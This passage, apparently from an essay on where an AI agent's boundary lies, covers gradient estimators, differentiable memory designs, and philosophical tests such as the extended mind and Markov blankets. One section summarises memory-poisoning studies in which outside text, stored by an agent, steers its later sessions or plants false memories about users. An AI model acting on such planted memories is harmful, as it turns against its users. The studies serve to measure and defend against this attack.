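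An agent can also give a correct final answer after a bad write to memory, which then causes trouble in a later task. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to check every update for lost information, damage to valid entries and unsupported additions. Compared with the best rival on each measure, its agent's rate of corrupted entries was 79.1 per cent lower and its rate of unsupported additions was 50.0 per cent lower.

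An agent can learn what to write without special memory operations. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) give a model a command line and a folder that lasts for one episode, and reward it only for completing its task. Average success rose from 17.4 to 54.4 per cent. When they left the memory actions out of the training update, success reached only 21.1 per cent, so most of the gain depended on learning from those actions. Another agent, trained with six dedicated memory tools, tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses and never stored an item, retrieved it and used it, so trial and error had almost no writes to reinforce.

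### What successful training leaves open

These results are a good reason to treat memory as part of the environment during training. Ordinary algorithms can learn to use a memory without being redesigned, and Toro Icarte and colleagues added each of their memories to a standard toolkit in fewer than 40 lines of code. The method needs returns that cover enough steps to include the point where a write becomes useful, and it benefits from a memory that is hard to misuse.

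These experiments don't settle whether the store is part of the environment. The comparison with the LSTM varied what the memory could hold and how the learner trained, as well as where the memory was located. Free bits and saved observations are both outside the policy, yet agents learned to use one far more reliably than the other, so the boundary between policy and memory can't explain that difference.

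More generally, every trajectory has the same probability under both framings, so the expected reward is the same function of the model's weights, and training should change those weights in the same direction. An engineer could train AtomMem with identical code and describe the result as a controller whose internal state is a database. Huo and colleagues come close to this description themselves. They place the memory in the environment, but in the same definition they call its contents the "internal memory state".

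## Whether learning gradients pass through the memory

AtomMem learned what to store because training made the writes in its successful attempts more likely. This training used the reward and the probability of each write, and needed no information about how the database works. If a store is built from differentiable operations, training can calculate more directly how a slightly different write would have changed the reward, by working backwards from the reward through the stored contents to the write that produced them.

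Such a store looks much like another layer of the network, so one possible test is that a memory store is part of the agent exactly when learning gradients pass through it. A gradient is the list of derivatives of the reward, or of an error measure called the loss, with respect to the model's weights. The test gives the wrong answer in some simple cases, although it is appealing because an engineer can apply it by inspecting the training code.

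### From the reward back to the write

Let θ stand for the model's weights, x for a write and f(x) for the reward that eventually follows. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, set out two ways to estimate how the expected reward changes with θ. The score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE, treats the write as a sampled action:

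∂/∂θ E[f(x)] = E[f(x) · ∂/∂θ log p(x; θ)]

Here p(x; θ) is the probability that the model writes x. The formula holds because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p. In practice, the model samples a write and receives a reward. Training then adjusts the weights to make that write more probable, in proportion to the reward. The formula doesn't contain the derivative of f, so anything can lie between the write and the reward, including a disk, a search engine or a colleague.

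The pathwise gradient treats the write as a smooth function x(z, θ) of the weights and some random noise z, whose distribution doesn't depend on the weights:

∂/∂θ E[f(x(z, θ))] = E[∂/∂θ f(x(z, θ))]

By the chain rule, the derivative on the right is f′(x) · ∂x/∂θ. Training therefore requires f′(x), which measures how a small change in the write affects the reward. It can be computed only if every step from the write to the reward has a known derivative. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, multiplies these derivatives together from the last step to the first.

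Schulman and colleagues point out that the score-function gradient works even when x is discrete or the reward jumps suddenly. But it is usually noisier, and the noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. The pathwise gradient becomes noisy when small changes have large, erratic effects, as they can over long periods. If the weights affect the reward both ways, the full gradient is the sum of two terms. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes software that combines them automatically.

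### Both gradients for a single bit

Suppose an agent writes one bit, which is 1 with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the reward equals the bit. At θ = 0, the probability of a 1 is 0.5.

The pathwise gradient requires a soft version of the bit, in which the store holds the number sigmoid(θ) itself. The reward is then also sigmoid(θ), and its derivative is sigmoid(θ) × (1 − sigmoid(θ)), which at θ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Nothing in the calculation is random, so the gradient's variance is 0.

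For the score-function gradient, the agent samples a bit. The derivative of log p is 0.5 if it writes a 1 and −0.5 if it writes a 0. Multiplying by the reward gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 or −0.5 × 0 = 0. The average is again 0.25, but each estimate is off by 0.25, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625.

Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the reward doesn't change the average gradient estimate. Schulman and colleagues recommend using the expected reward as the baseline. Here the expected reward is 0.5, and subtracting it removes all the noise, because (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 and (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) both equal 0.25. A baseline rarely removes all the noise in larger problems.

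The soft bit gives the right gradient for the sampled bit because the reward is linear in the stored value. If the reward were the cube of that value, the true gradient for the sampled bit would still be 0.25, because cubing a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, but the soft bit would give 3 × 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.1875. A common compromise, the straight-through estimator, stores an actual bit but uses the soft bit's derivative in the backward pass. Its gradient averages 0.375 here. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, prove that for common discrete variables no pathwise estimator is exact for every differentiable reward. They aim instead for exactness on polynomials up to a chosen degree.

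### Two ways to cut the signal

Training code often uses a stop-gradient to block one of these signals. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines a stop-gradient as an operation that leaves a value unchanged but has a derivative of zero. A stop-gradient on the soft store leaves the reward at 0.5 but makes its derivative with respect to θ 0. It makes no difference for the sampled bit, because the score-function estimate never used the store's derivative.

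The score-function signal depends instead on which rewards training credits to each write. Suppose the agent writes the bit on Monday, the reward arrives on Thursday, and training credits each write only with rewards from its own session. Monday's write then has a total reward of 0, so the gradient estimate is 0 whichever bit the agent wrote.

| Training set-up | Soft store, pathwise gradient | Sampled bit, score-function gradient |
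|---|---|---|
| No cut | 0.25 | 0.25 on average |
| Stop-gradient on the store | 0 | 0.25 on average |
| Credit for sampled writes ends with the session | 0.25 | 0 |

The 0.25 in the last row depends on training still backpropagating from Thursday's reward to Monday's write. Training on each session separately removes both signals.

The agent can still use the stored value after either gradient cut. *M2AdaptVLA* (2026) describes a robot-control model with a memory. At the end of each training segment, a stop-gradient is applied to the accumulated memory, and the next segment starts from the same numbers. Training replays the last write before the boundary, so later errors can still correct that write, but not the changes accumulated before it.

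When the memory is a text file, only the score-function signal is available. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with coding agents, this signal carried across the point where the context window was cleared, and the model learned to write a file before that point and use it afterwards. Both the memory and the credit lasted only until the end of the episode. Whether an agent trained this way is myopic about later episodes is a separate question.

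### Early differentiable memories

The first well-known designs, from 2014 to 2016, are now history, but they show clearly what each gradient requires. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, called the controller, to a table of numbers. An ordinary computer reads one location at a time, and the choice of location has no derivative. Their controller instead reads a weighted average of all locations, Σ w(i)M(i), where M(i) is the content of location i and the weights w(i) add up to 1. To write, it partly erases every location and adds new content, both in proportion to the location's weight.

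Suppose a memory has two empty locations, and the controller writes a number a with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the locations hold 0.9a and 0.1a. If it later reads with the same weights, it gets 0.9 × 0.9a + 0.1 × 0.1a = 0.82a. The derivative of this result with respect to a is 0.82, so an error when reading produces a correction to the earlier write. The result also has derivatives with respect to the weights, so the controller can also learn where to write.

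In Graves and colleagues' diagram, a dashed line separates the machine from the outside world, and the memory is on the machine's side. Learning gradients pass through the memory, so the gradient test also places it inside the agent.

The Differentiable Neural Computer followed in 2016, with a controller that could free locations it no longer needed and follow links recording the order of its writes. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes training it on random networks and then testing it on routes through the London Underground. Wayne and Graves also trained it by reinforcement learning to rearrange coloured blocks, with points for good sequences of moves but no correct answers to copy. Schulman and colleagues' formula shows how the two gradients can combine here. The score function turns the points into a signal at each sampled move, and backpropagation carries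 that signal back through the memory to the writes that influenced the move.

Soft access takes a lot of computation, because every read and write involves every location. Many useful tools, such as search engines, also accept only discrete requests. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, therefore gave their controller a memory tape with a head that moves one cell left, one cell right or not at all. The controller samples each move and learns how to move with REINFORCE, but it uses backpropagation to learn what numbers to put in the cell. A reward thus affects a single write through both the score function, for its position, and the pathwise gradient, for its content. Under the gradient test, the contents of the tape would be inside the agent and the position of the head would be outside it.

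The design solved only simple tasks, such as copying or reversing a sequence, and its gradients were hard to get right. Zaremba and Sutskever found errors in their early versions by shrinking the task until they could list every possible sequence of actions and compute the exact gradient. For the single bit above, there are two possible sequences and the exact gradient is 0.25.

### Caches with stopped gradients

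Another older group of designs keeps the results of earlier computation but stops the gradient at the cache. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced Transformer-XL, which processes a long text in segments and saves the network's internal activity from each segment for use in the next. *Efficient Transformers* (2020) gives the input at each layer as [SG(previous segment) ∘ current segment], where SG is a stop-gradient and ∘ joins the two. Dai and colleagues found that the model could use dependencies 450 per cent longer than an ordinary transformer could.

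In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to a memory of up to 262,000 tokens, from which one layer retrieves the 32 entries that best match each new token. They did not backpropagate into the memory because doing so would require recomputing every entry at each training step, since the entries depend on the model's changing weights. Without backpropagation into the memory, the model can reuse old entries, although these become slightly out of date. An 8,192-token memory reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 17.20 to 14.42 on long web documents.

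Neither gradient in the table reaches these writes. The model doesn't sample them, and the stop-gradient blocks the pathwise signal from later segments. The weights that produce the entries are trained only on how well those entries work within their own segment. Even so, the model came to depend on the memory. Most of the retrieving layer's attention heads attended almost entirely to it, and in a collection of formal proofs the model retrieved the definitions of lemmas it needed.

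A designer can remove the stop-gradient. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), built on the Transformer-XL code, passes a small set of memory vectors from one segment to the next and lets gradients flow back through them. By the gradient test, its memory is part of the agent and Transformer-XL's is not, even though both store a network's activity for that network to use later.

### Memory that learns during use

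Since 2025, much of the work on memory within models has concerned parts of a network that keep changing after training. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses a small neural network inside a larger one as the memory. For each token, the larger network produces a key k and a value v, and the memory takes a step of gradient descent on the loss ‖M(k) − v‖², which trains it to return v when given k. Suppose the memory is a single number M, starting at 0, with k = v = 1 and a step size of 0.25. The derivative of (M − 1)² at 0 is −2, so M moves to 0.5. Seeing the same pair again moves it to 0.75. The full rule also includes momentum and gradual forgetting.

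The update from this gradient writes to the memory, and the gradient comes from the memory's own error rather than a later reward. Behrouz and colleagues call this the inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts everything else, including the weights that produce the keys and values. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because typically no skill remains once the memory is cleared. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the Titans memory to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

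Designs of this type differ on whether a later loss can reach an earlier write:

- *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains the starting weights for the loss they will produce after the inner loop has changed them, which requires gradients of gradients.
- *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes backpropagation through the memory's updates from one chunk of text to the next.
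- *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) avoids this and learns at each position from information available at that position.

Learning gradients can also pass through the memory during training but not during use. In *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), a model takes up to five gradient steps to encode a text in a few memory vectors, then answers questions without seeing the text. Training propagates the error in the answer back through those steps to improve the model's weights and the memory's starting values, which are both fixed afterward. The model still writes to memory by gradient descent, but those steps only reduce its error in reconstructing the text from memory, so wrong answers no longer affect how it writes.

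In *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), a small network called the writer adds a removable patch to a table that a language model already uses. During training, gradients from the loss on later passages flow back through the whole chain of writes. After training, the writer runs forward without gradients. A small prototype kept 16 of 16 facts after a second write, compared with 2 to 4 when gradient steps did the writing. The gradient test would count the patch as part of the agent only during training, even though the same computation produces and applies it afterward. Applied strictly, the test would also exclude the model's own layers from any deployed agent with fixed weights.

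### Counterexamples to the gradient test

A defender of the test can reply that a store belongs to the agent if gradients passed through it during training. This reply covers deployed models, but two kinds of counterexample remain.

Gradients can pass through things that are clearly not part of the agent. Engineers can write differentiable physics simulators. Suppose a simulated robot throws a ball at 45 degrees over flat ground, and the reward depends on where the ball lands. The ball travels v²/g, where v is its initial speed and g is gravitational acceleration, about 10 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it travels 10 metres, and the derivative, 2v/g, is 2 metres for each extra metre per second. Training can use this derivative to correct the throw, so the gradient passes through the ball's whole flight, although the ball is not part of the robot. If the engineer switched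 to a simulator that returned only the landing point, training could use the score function instead, and neither the robot nor the ball would have changed.

Some things that any ordinary description places inside the agent also block gradients. In a finite-state controller, the current node is the agent's only internal state, but a jump from node 1 to node 2 has no derivative. *State Space Attention* (2026) describes a network that selects which chunks of earlier text to keep in its internal memory and which to drop. These choices are all-or-nothing, so training relies on the straight-through estimator. Even then, a dropped chunk contributes no direct gradient from reading. In a language model, each token of an answer is normally sampled at random, so no exact pathwise gradient runs from the end of a sentence back through the sampled words to its beginning, yet MiniMax's boundary treats the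 whole output as a single action by the model.

Loosening the definition doesn't help much. If score-function credit also counted, the files that coding agents learn to write would be part of the agent, but so would everything else its actions affect on the way to a reward, including the cookie in the gravity domain. If it were enough that someone could build a differentiable version of the store, the ball would again count as part of the agent.

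Something can work as memory even if no gradient passes through it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning agents can use features of their surroundings as memory, and concludes that a memory process can extend across the boundary between agent and environment.

The underlying problem is that both methods estimate the same quantity. In the one-bit example both give 0.25, and a given system's expected reward is the same function of its weights under both framings. The choice of estimator depends on what the training software can compute.

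### What the gradient test does measure

The test does measure whether the training software has a differentiable model of every step between a write and its reward, and whether the developer lets it use that model. This strongly affects what an agent can learn to write. If a write consists of 1,000 numbers, a pathwise gradient gives a separate correction for each number after one attempt. The score function applies only the total reward to all 1,000, so it takes many attempts to identify which numbers mattered. This is one reason designers of text-based memories put so much effort into finer rewards, while designers of differentiable memories can often train on prediction error alone.

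The test does not reliably show how closely a store is bound to one model, because joint training can bind them without any gradient through the store. Wu found that a writer trained with one version of a model kept only about a fifth of its benefit when moved to a later version. Fei and colleagues point out that Memory-R1, an earlier system, uses reward to train both the model that manages an external store and the model that answers from it, so a better answer may come from better reading rather than better notes. Their own method avoids this by keeping the reader fixed. In both cases the notes are ordinary text, and no gradient passes through them.

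## Control, exclusive access and reliance as tests

Whether gradients pass through a store depends on how the agent was trained. Other tests apply to an agent already in use, whatever its training. Some are based on who can change the store, and others on how much the agent depends on it. All are informal, and each gives an odd result in at least one simple case.

### What the agent can change at will

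Sutton and Barto's rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" is outside the agent. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, though the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. An agent often knows how its reward is calculated, but the calculation still has to be outside the agent, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left.

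Under this rule, whatever the agent can't freely change is outside it, but it doesn't follow that whatever the agent can freely change is inside. The rule therefore places the cart's unreliable bit in the environment, but doesn't settle where a bit that never failed would belong.

The weights are a counterexample to the rule. A deployed language model can't change its weights, so a literal reading places them in the environment and leaves nothing in the agent to choose an action. A defender could reply that the policy belongs to the agent by definition and that the rule is for doubtful cases such as motors and batteries, which is probably how Sutton and Barto meant it. But a memory store is a doubtful case because it shapes later behaviour, as the policy does, and the rule provides no way to decide which things share the policy's exemption.

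Sutton and Barto add that, in practice, choosing a task's states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary between agent and environment. This seems to put a memory store outside the agent if writing to it is one of the actions. But they also allow "totally mental" actions, such as choosing what to think about, so an action needn't affect anything people would ordinarily place outside the agent.

### Exclusive access

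*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) suggests using controllability and coupling to decide what belongs to a language agent, which has no body to separate it from its surroundings. Wikipedia is outside the agent because other users may modify it unexpectedly. An offline copy that only the agent can write to is controllable, so it can count as internal memory. Similarly, running code in the agent's own virtual environment is internal reasoning, while running it on an external machine is an action on the world.

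Parts are coupled when a developer designed them to depend on each other. Suppose one prompt proposes plans and another evaluates them. Sumers and colleagues would treat the two as one agent if neither is much use alone, but they might be two agents if each is useful separately.

Exclusive access is too weak a test of whether something belongs to an agent. Suppose an agent is the only program allowed to set an office thermostat, and it can also read the setting. The agent can control the setting as well as it can control a private notes file, but few people would call the setting part of the agent. Coupling doesn't clearly separate the two cases either, because the thermostat is useful without the agent, and so is a notes file that lists customer preferences in plain English.

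An agent can easily lose exclusive control of a memory store without any change in what is read or written. A developer using Claude Managed Agents can give a second session write access to a store. Even if the second session never writes anything, no single agent now has exclusive control, so under this test the store counts as part of the environment. A statistical boundary such as a Markov blanket would stay where it was, because an unused permission has no effect on the data.

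Controllability also can't settle the question because applying the test requires first deciding what the agent is. For example, a background process now writes many of ChatGPT's memories. If the agent is only the model that answers the user, those memories were written by something else and are outside the agent, but if the agent is the whole product, it wrote them itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a recurring question about the unit of analysis, since a model may have an ability with a harness that it lacks on its own.

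Sumers and colleagues don't insist on their test. They add that practitioners may choose the framing they prefer, as long as it is consistent and useful for their own work. This is good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a safety claim about "the agent" also applies to its notes.

### Otto's notebook

Reliance tests ignore permissions and look at the part a store plays in the agent's behaviour. They descend from an argument about people by two philosophers, Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. The argument runs as follows:

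1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it.
2. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays in guiding action.
3. The notebook entry plays the same role for Otto as the memory does for Inga.
4. Being inside or outside the skin is not a relevant difference in itself. To assume that it is would be to assume the answer.
5. No other difference between the two cases is deep enough to matter.
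6. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook held part of what made this true.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the conclusion from beliefs to the person, which gives the inside framing. They argue that standing beliefs are part of who someone is, so Otto himself is a system made up of a human being and a notebook.

AI memory researchers usually classify memory stores by location. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), for instance, defines external memory as anything that stores knowledge outside the model's parameters or state. The label is convenient, but it is no reason to draw the agent's boundary in the same place.

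Most objections concern step 5. One is that someone could steal or alter Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility doesn't deprive her of the belief. Another is that Otto has to read his information, whereas Inga simply remembers hers. Clark and Chalmers answer that if Otto and the notebook form one system, reading is a flow of information within it. They also argue that their account is simpler. If we said that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook, as if we explained everything Inga does by her beliefs about her own memory.

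They list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers doubt whether the last criterion is necessary. They expect the Internet to fail several of the criteria for most people, though some files on a person's own computer might pass.

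Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto inside the skin, who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake and so walks to 51st Street. Such twins are common among language-model agents. Thousands of customers use the same weights with different memory stores, so the weights can't explain why one assistant drafts an email and another drafts notes for a phone call. The view that memory is outside the agent explains this by a difference in input, which is the extra step Clark and Chalmers describe.

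Reliance also has a counterexample. Suppose an agent checks a central bank's exchange rate before every quotation and never questions it. The rate has the first three features, but the bank publishes it for everyone, and the agent plays no part in setting it. The fourth feature might exclude the rate, but Clark and Chalmers question whether that feature is necessary. They may accept such cases, since they suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals could hold some of that customer's beliefs.

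### Stores that agents rarely open

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) applies the conditions to language agents. In one experiment, a user planning a trip stated five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and later asked for all of them. The agent could see only the last four messages. It recalled none of the constraints without a memory tool and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one, depending on the model.

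The agents saved 7 to 17 items in each run but read from the store only once, when the user asked, and that read returned at most eight items. Every constraint they missed was in the store but not among the items returned. Unlike Otto with his notebook, these agents hardly ever consulted their store. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the speed of a store makes it available, while the software around the model determines whether the agent consults it and acts on the result. They don't count this store as extended working memory.

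The tests do count a memory store as part of the agent when the harness checks it before every action. In one experiment, a model triaged 24 security alerts, half of which repeated earlier ones, and the harness could spend about 100 milliseconds per turn looking for repeats. With a store running inside the same program, the agent never investigated a repeat. When each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, the harness had no time for any, and the agent investigated an average of 7.2 of the 12 repeats.

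So a store can drop out of the agent's working memory, with its contents unchanged, because someone moved it to a distant server. Khan and Lipizzi accept this because they define working memory relative to the speed of its user. By their definition, a slow enough thinker could use the distant server as working memory, and Otto's notebook, which takes seconds to consult, is long-term memory.

*The Library Theorem* (2026) adds that a file store extends the system only when the model consults it instead of answering from its weights alone. Applied strictly, this test would make a store part of the agent for some questions and not for others, even within one session.

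### Coupled to a system or part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that all such arguments commit the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa also argue that if carrying, using and trusting a notebook could make it part of someone's memory, then doing the same with a rock could make the rock part of it too.

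In their view, the nature of the processes in the object is what matters. They propose that cognition must involve non-derived content, meaning representations that don't get their meaning from social convention. Written words depend on such a convention, but nobody has agreed on what the firing of a particular group of neurons means.

In a passage quoted in the 2010 blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, Clark replies that it is "almost unintelligible" to call one part of a thinking system cognitive or noncognitive. Like a notebook, a single neuron doesn't think, so the question is whether the notebook belongs to a system that does. Clark's longer reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding but also finds a couple of real disagreements.

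The rock holds no address, so it can't guide Otto to 53rd Street however much he trusts it. That weakens the example, because Clark and Chalmers' argument depends on what the notebook's contents do. Clark also suggests that one theory of storing, transforming and retrieving information might cover both brains and notebooks. Adams and Aizawa answer that DVD players and mobile phones process information too, but on different principles from brains.

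Non-derived content is hard to use as a test for AI agents. It can't separate a context window from a file, because the text in both gets its meaning from convention. It is also unclear whether a network's weights have non-derived content, and a cart with one bit of memory is an agent in the technical sense whether or not it has a mind. The logical objection is more useful, because however heavily a model relies on its notes, we can still describe them as something outside it. Khan and Lipizzi concede this, claiming only that a fast store can fill the same functional role as a context window, and that their measurements would stand even if the philosophy were wrong.

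### What a second writer does

Control and reliance give conflicting answers when an outsider influences a store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured such influence in five memory systems over 93 task sequences. In each sequence, the outsider could add text to something the agent read only once, in the first session, and had no access to the store, the user's requests or the memory software.

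Four of the systems stored some version of the outsider's text in at least 97 per cent of runs, and the fifth in 61 per cent. In 14.5 to 45.7 per cent of runs, depending on the system, the agent did what the outsider wanted in at least one later session. When the agents already had memories of about 50 ordinary conversations and worked on a wider mix of tasks, the outsider's text had no later effect in one system, but still had an effect in 45 per cent of runs in another.

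The ten agents in *MemPoison* (2026) were 91 to 97 per cent accurate on clean cases, but planted memories corrupted 55 to 67 per cent of undefended cases. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could lead ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories about their users.

A store can therefore pass the exclusive-access test while an outsider determines some of its contents. In the *MemoryDojo* runs, only the agent's own software wrote to memory. If the test ruled out all outside influence, no store would count as part of the agent, because almost everything useful in a notes file comes from outside, including the salesperson's remark about Acme.

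Misleading an agent still differs formally from editing its file. Editing the Acme file bypasses the agent's observations, whereas misleading text arrives as an ordinary observation, which the agent stores using its ordinary update rule. On the inside framing, an outsider who supplies such text has deceived the agent, while on the outside framing, the outsider has caused the agent to put misleading information in its environment, where the agent will read it later.

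Reliance makes the problem worse. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found that the more vulnerable one saved memories more permissively and loaded them automatically into every new session. It concludes that agents that write and read more freely are proportionally easier to poison. The notebook counted as part of Otto because he used it constantly and trusted it automatically. By the same test, the stores that most clearly count as part of an agent may also be the ones through which outsiders can most easily change its behaviour.

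Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into the notebook, and leave the question open. A planted entry has the first three features as fully as a genuine one, so only a requirement of past endorsement could exclude it. But the systems in *MemoryDojo* save material automatically at the end of each session, without anything like a decision to endorse it, so that requirement would also exclude most of their genuine memories.

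### Memory without any intention to store

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues leave the boundary between agent and environment where it is and measure how much memory the environment saves the agent. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. A folded page corner is an example, because a reader who sees it must have seen the page unfolded before. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing information about what the agent will observe next, because the artifact already implies the missing observation.

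Their definition of externalised memory compares performance in two environments, one with artifacts and a copy in which the artifacts no longer guarantee anything about the past. Suppose an agent with capacity C, measured by the number of weights it can learn, achieves performance P in the first environment. The agent externalises memory if every agent of the same design with capacity C or less performs worse than P in the copy. Martin's slides from May 2026 add a second condition, that some agent with a larger capacity C′ does no better than P in the copy. The difference C′ − C is an upper bound on the memory externalised.

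In the experiments, simulated agents had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid whose cells differed only in faint random patterns. Each arrival earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start. In some versions, the shortest path was visible on the ground. Martin and colleagues ran every combination 30 times with different random seeds. With the path visible, agents with 16 weights per action reached the goal 6,466.93 times on average. Without it, agents with 64 weights per action reached it 1,920.57 times. By this comparison, the path replaced at most 64 − 16 = 48 weights per action.

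The experimenters drew that path. In another version, the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved. It got no reward for leaving or following the trail, and it couldn't move without leaving one. Agents with 256 weights and a trail averaged 7,599.07 arrivals, against 6,434.30 for agents with 400 weights and no trail. This result is less convincing than the first, because agents with 256 weights and no trail also outperformed the larger agents, averaging 6,841.67. Among agents with 256 weights, the trail raised average arrivals by about 11 per cent.

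The agents in these experiments never intended to store anything. Memory in this sense therefore does not require an agent to decide to write or to freely control what it writes. Sutton and Barto's rule would put the trail in the environment.

The definition also covers things that record nothing about the agent's past. Geometric landmarks passed the test in one comparison, and a road sign would pass too. Martin and colleagues suggest that, for learning to navigate, reading may be more fundamental than writing. It seems simpler to say that the test detects surroundings that help the agent, and that memory is one way they can help.

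The measure has a different limit when applied to language models. Adding weights would not let a model recall on Thursday what a salesperson told it on Monday, because training ended long before. The comparison agent cannot make up the difference by growing larger, so the upper bound is infinite.

### Six cases

The table applies each test to a deployed language-model agent. Adams and Aizawa's column shows whether something meets their condition for being part of a mind, which is narrower than being part of an agent. Martin and colleagues' column shows what counts as external memory, which doesn't change where the boundary between the agent and its environment lies.

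| Case | Sutton and Barto: arbitrary control | Sumers and colleagues: controllability and coupling | Clark and Chalmers: availability and trust | Adams and Aizawa: non-derived content | Martin and colleagues: capacity saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Outside | Inside, by coupling | Inside | Disputed | Internal capacity |
| Context window | Outside | Mixed: closely coupled, but users and tools add text | Inside, for text the model trusts | Fails | External, if it shows earlier events |
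| Private notes file | No verdict | Inside | Inside, if the agent routinely consults it | Fails | External, if it saves capacity |
| User-editable memory | Outside | Outside | Inside, if the agent routinely consults it | Fails | External, if it saves capacity |
| Store shared by several agents | Outside | Outside | Inside, perhaps for several agents at once | Fails | External, if it saves capacity |
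| Public website | Outside | Outside | Usually outside | Fails | External only if it reflects the agent's past |

The control and reliance tests conflict most directly over memory that users can edit, which is also the most common kind in the products people use. The user's ability to edit the file puts it outside the agent under the control test but makes no difference under the reliance test.

Shared stores raise a problem that Otto's notebook doesn't. Hu and colleagues describe stores that help teams of agents avoid contradicting one another, and social simulations in which a public log of interactions serves as every agent's memory. If relying on a store makes it part of an agent, then agents that rely on the same store overlap, and a write by one changes part of all the others and can also influence them. The exclusive access test avoids this overlap because at most one agent can have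 exclusive access to a store. It is therefore more practical for anyone who needs to count agents or trace a bad entry to whoever wrote it.

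## Markov blankets around a model and its store

Control and reliance both come in degrees, so people can disagree about whether a store passes those tests. A Markov blanket gives an exact condition. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside statistically independent of what lies outside. With μ for the internal variables, η for the external ones and b for the blanket, the condition is

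p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

Anyone who already knows b learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses a house alarm as an example. A neighbour, John, phones when he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when it is silent. The Markov blanket of John's call is the alarm and the tinnitus. Once both are known, learning whether a burglar or a cat set off the alarm doesn't change the probability of a call.

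A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its own arrows lead to) and its co-parents (the children's other parents). The blanket includes co-parents because, once an effect is known, learning about one possible cause gives information about the others. For example, if either movement in the house or a power surge can set off an alarm, and the alarm went off without a surge, movement becomes more likely.

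The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues later used blankets as boundaries between organisms and their surroundings, as part of the free energy principle, a theory that describes living systems as inferring the hidden causes of what they sense. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, which the outside influences directly but the inside does not, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues point out in *Causal blankets* (2020) that the equation treats inside and outside symmetrically. It therefore gives no direction of influence and can't be used to derive this division.

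### A blanket for one call and a blanket for a run

A small network describes one call to a language model:

- The world has an arrow to the observation, such as a user's message.
- The observation and the store have arrows to the retrieved text.
- The observation and the retrieved text have arrows to the intermediate results that the model computes, and these have an arrow to its output.
- The output has arrows to the next state of the world and the next state of the store, and each of these also depends on its own previous state.

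If only the model's intermediate results are internal, their Markov blanket consists of the observation and the retrieved text (sensory variables) and the output (an active variable). Once the sentence about Acme's preference is in the context window, the file on disk gives no further information about how the model will compute its draft. A single call therefore has a Markov blanket that leaves the store outside, and a memory write is part of the output.

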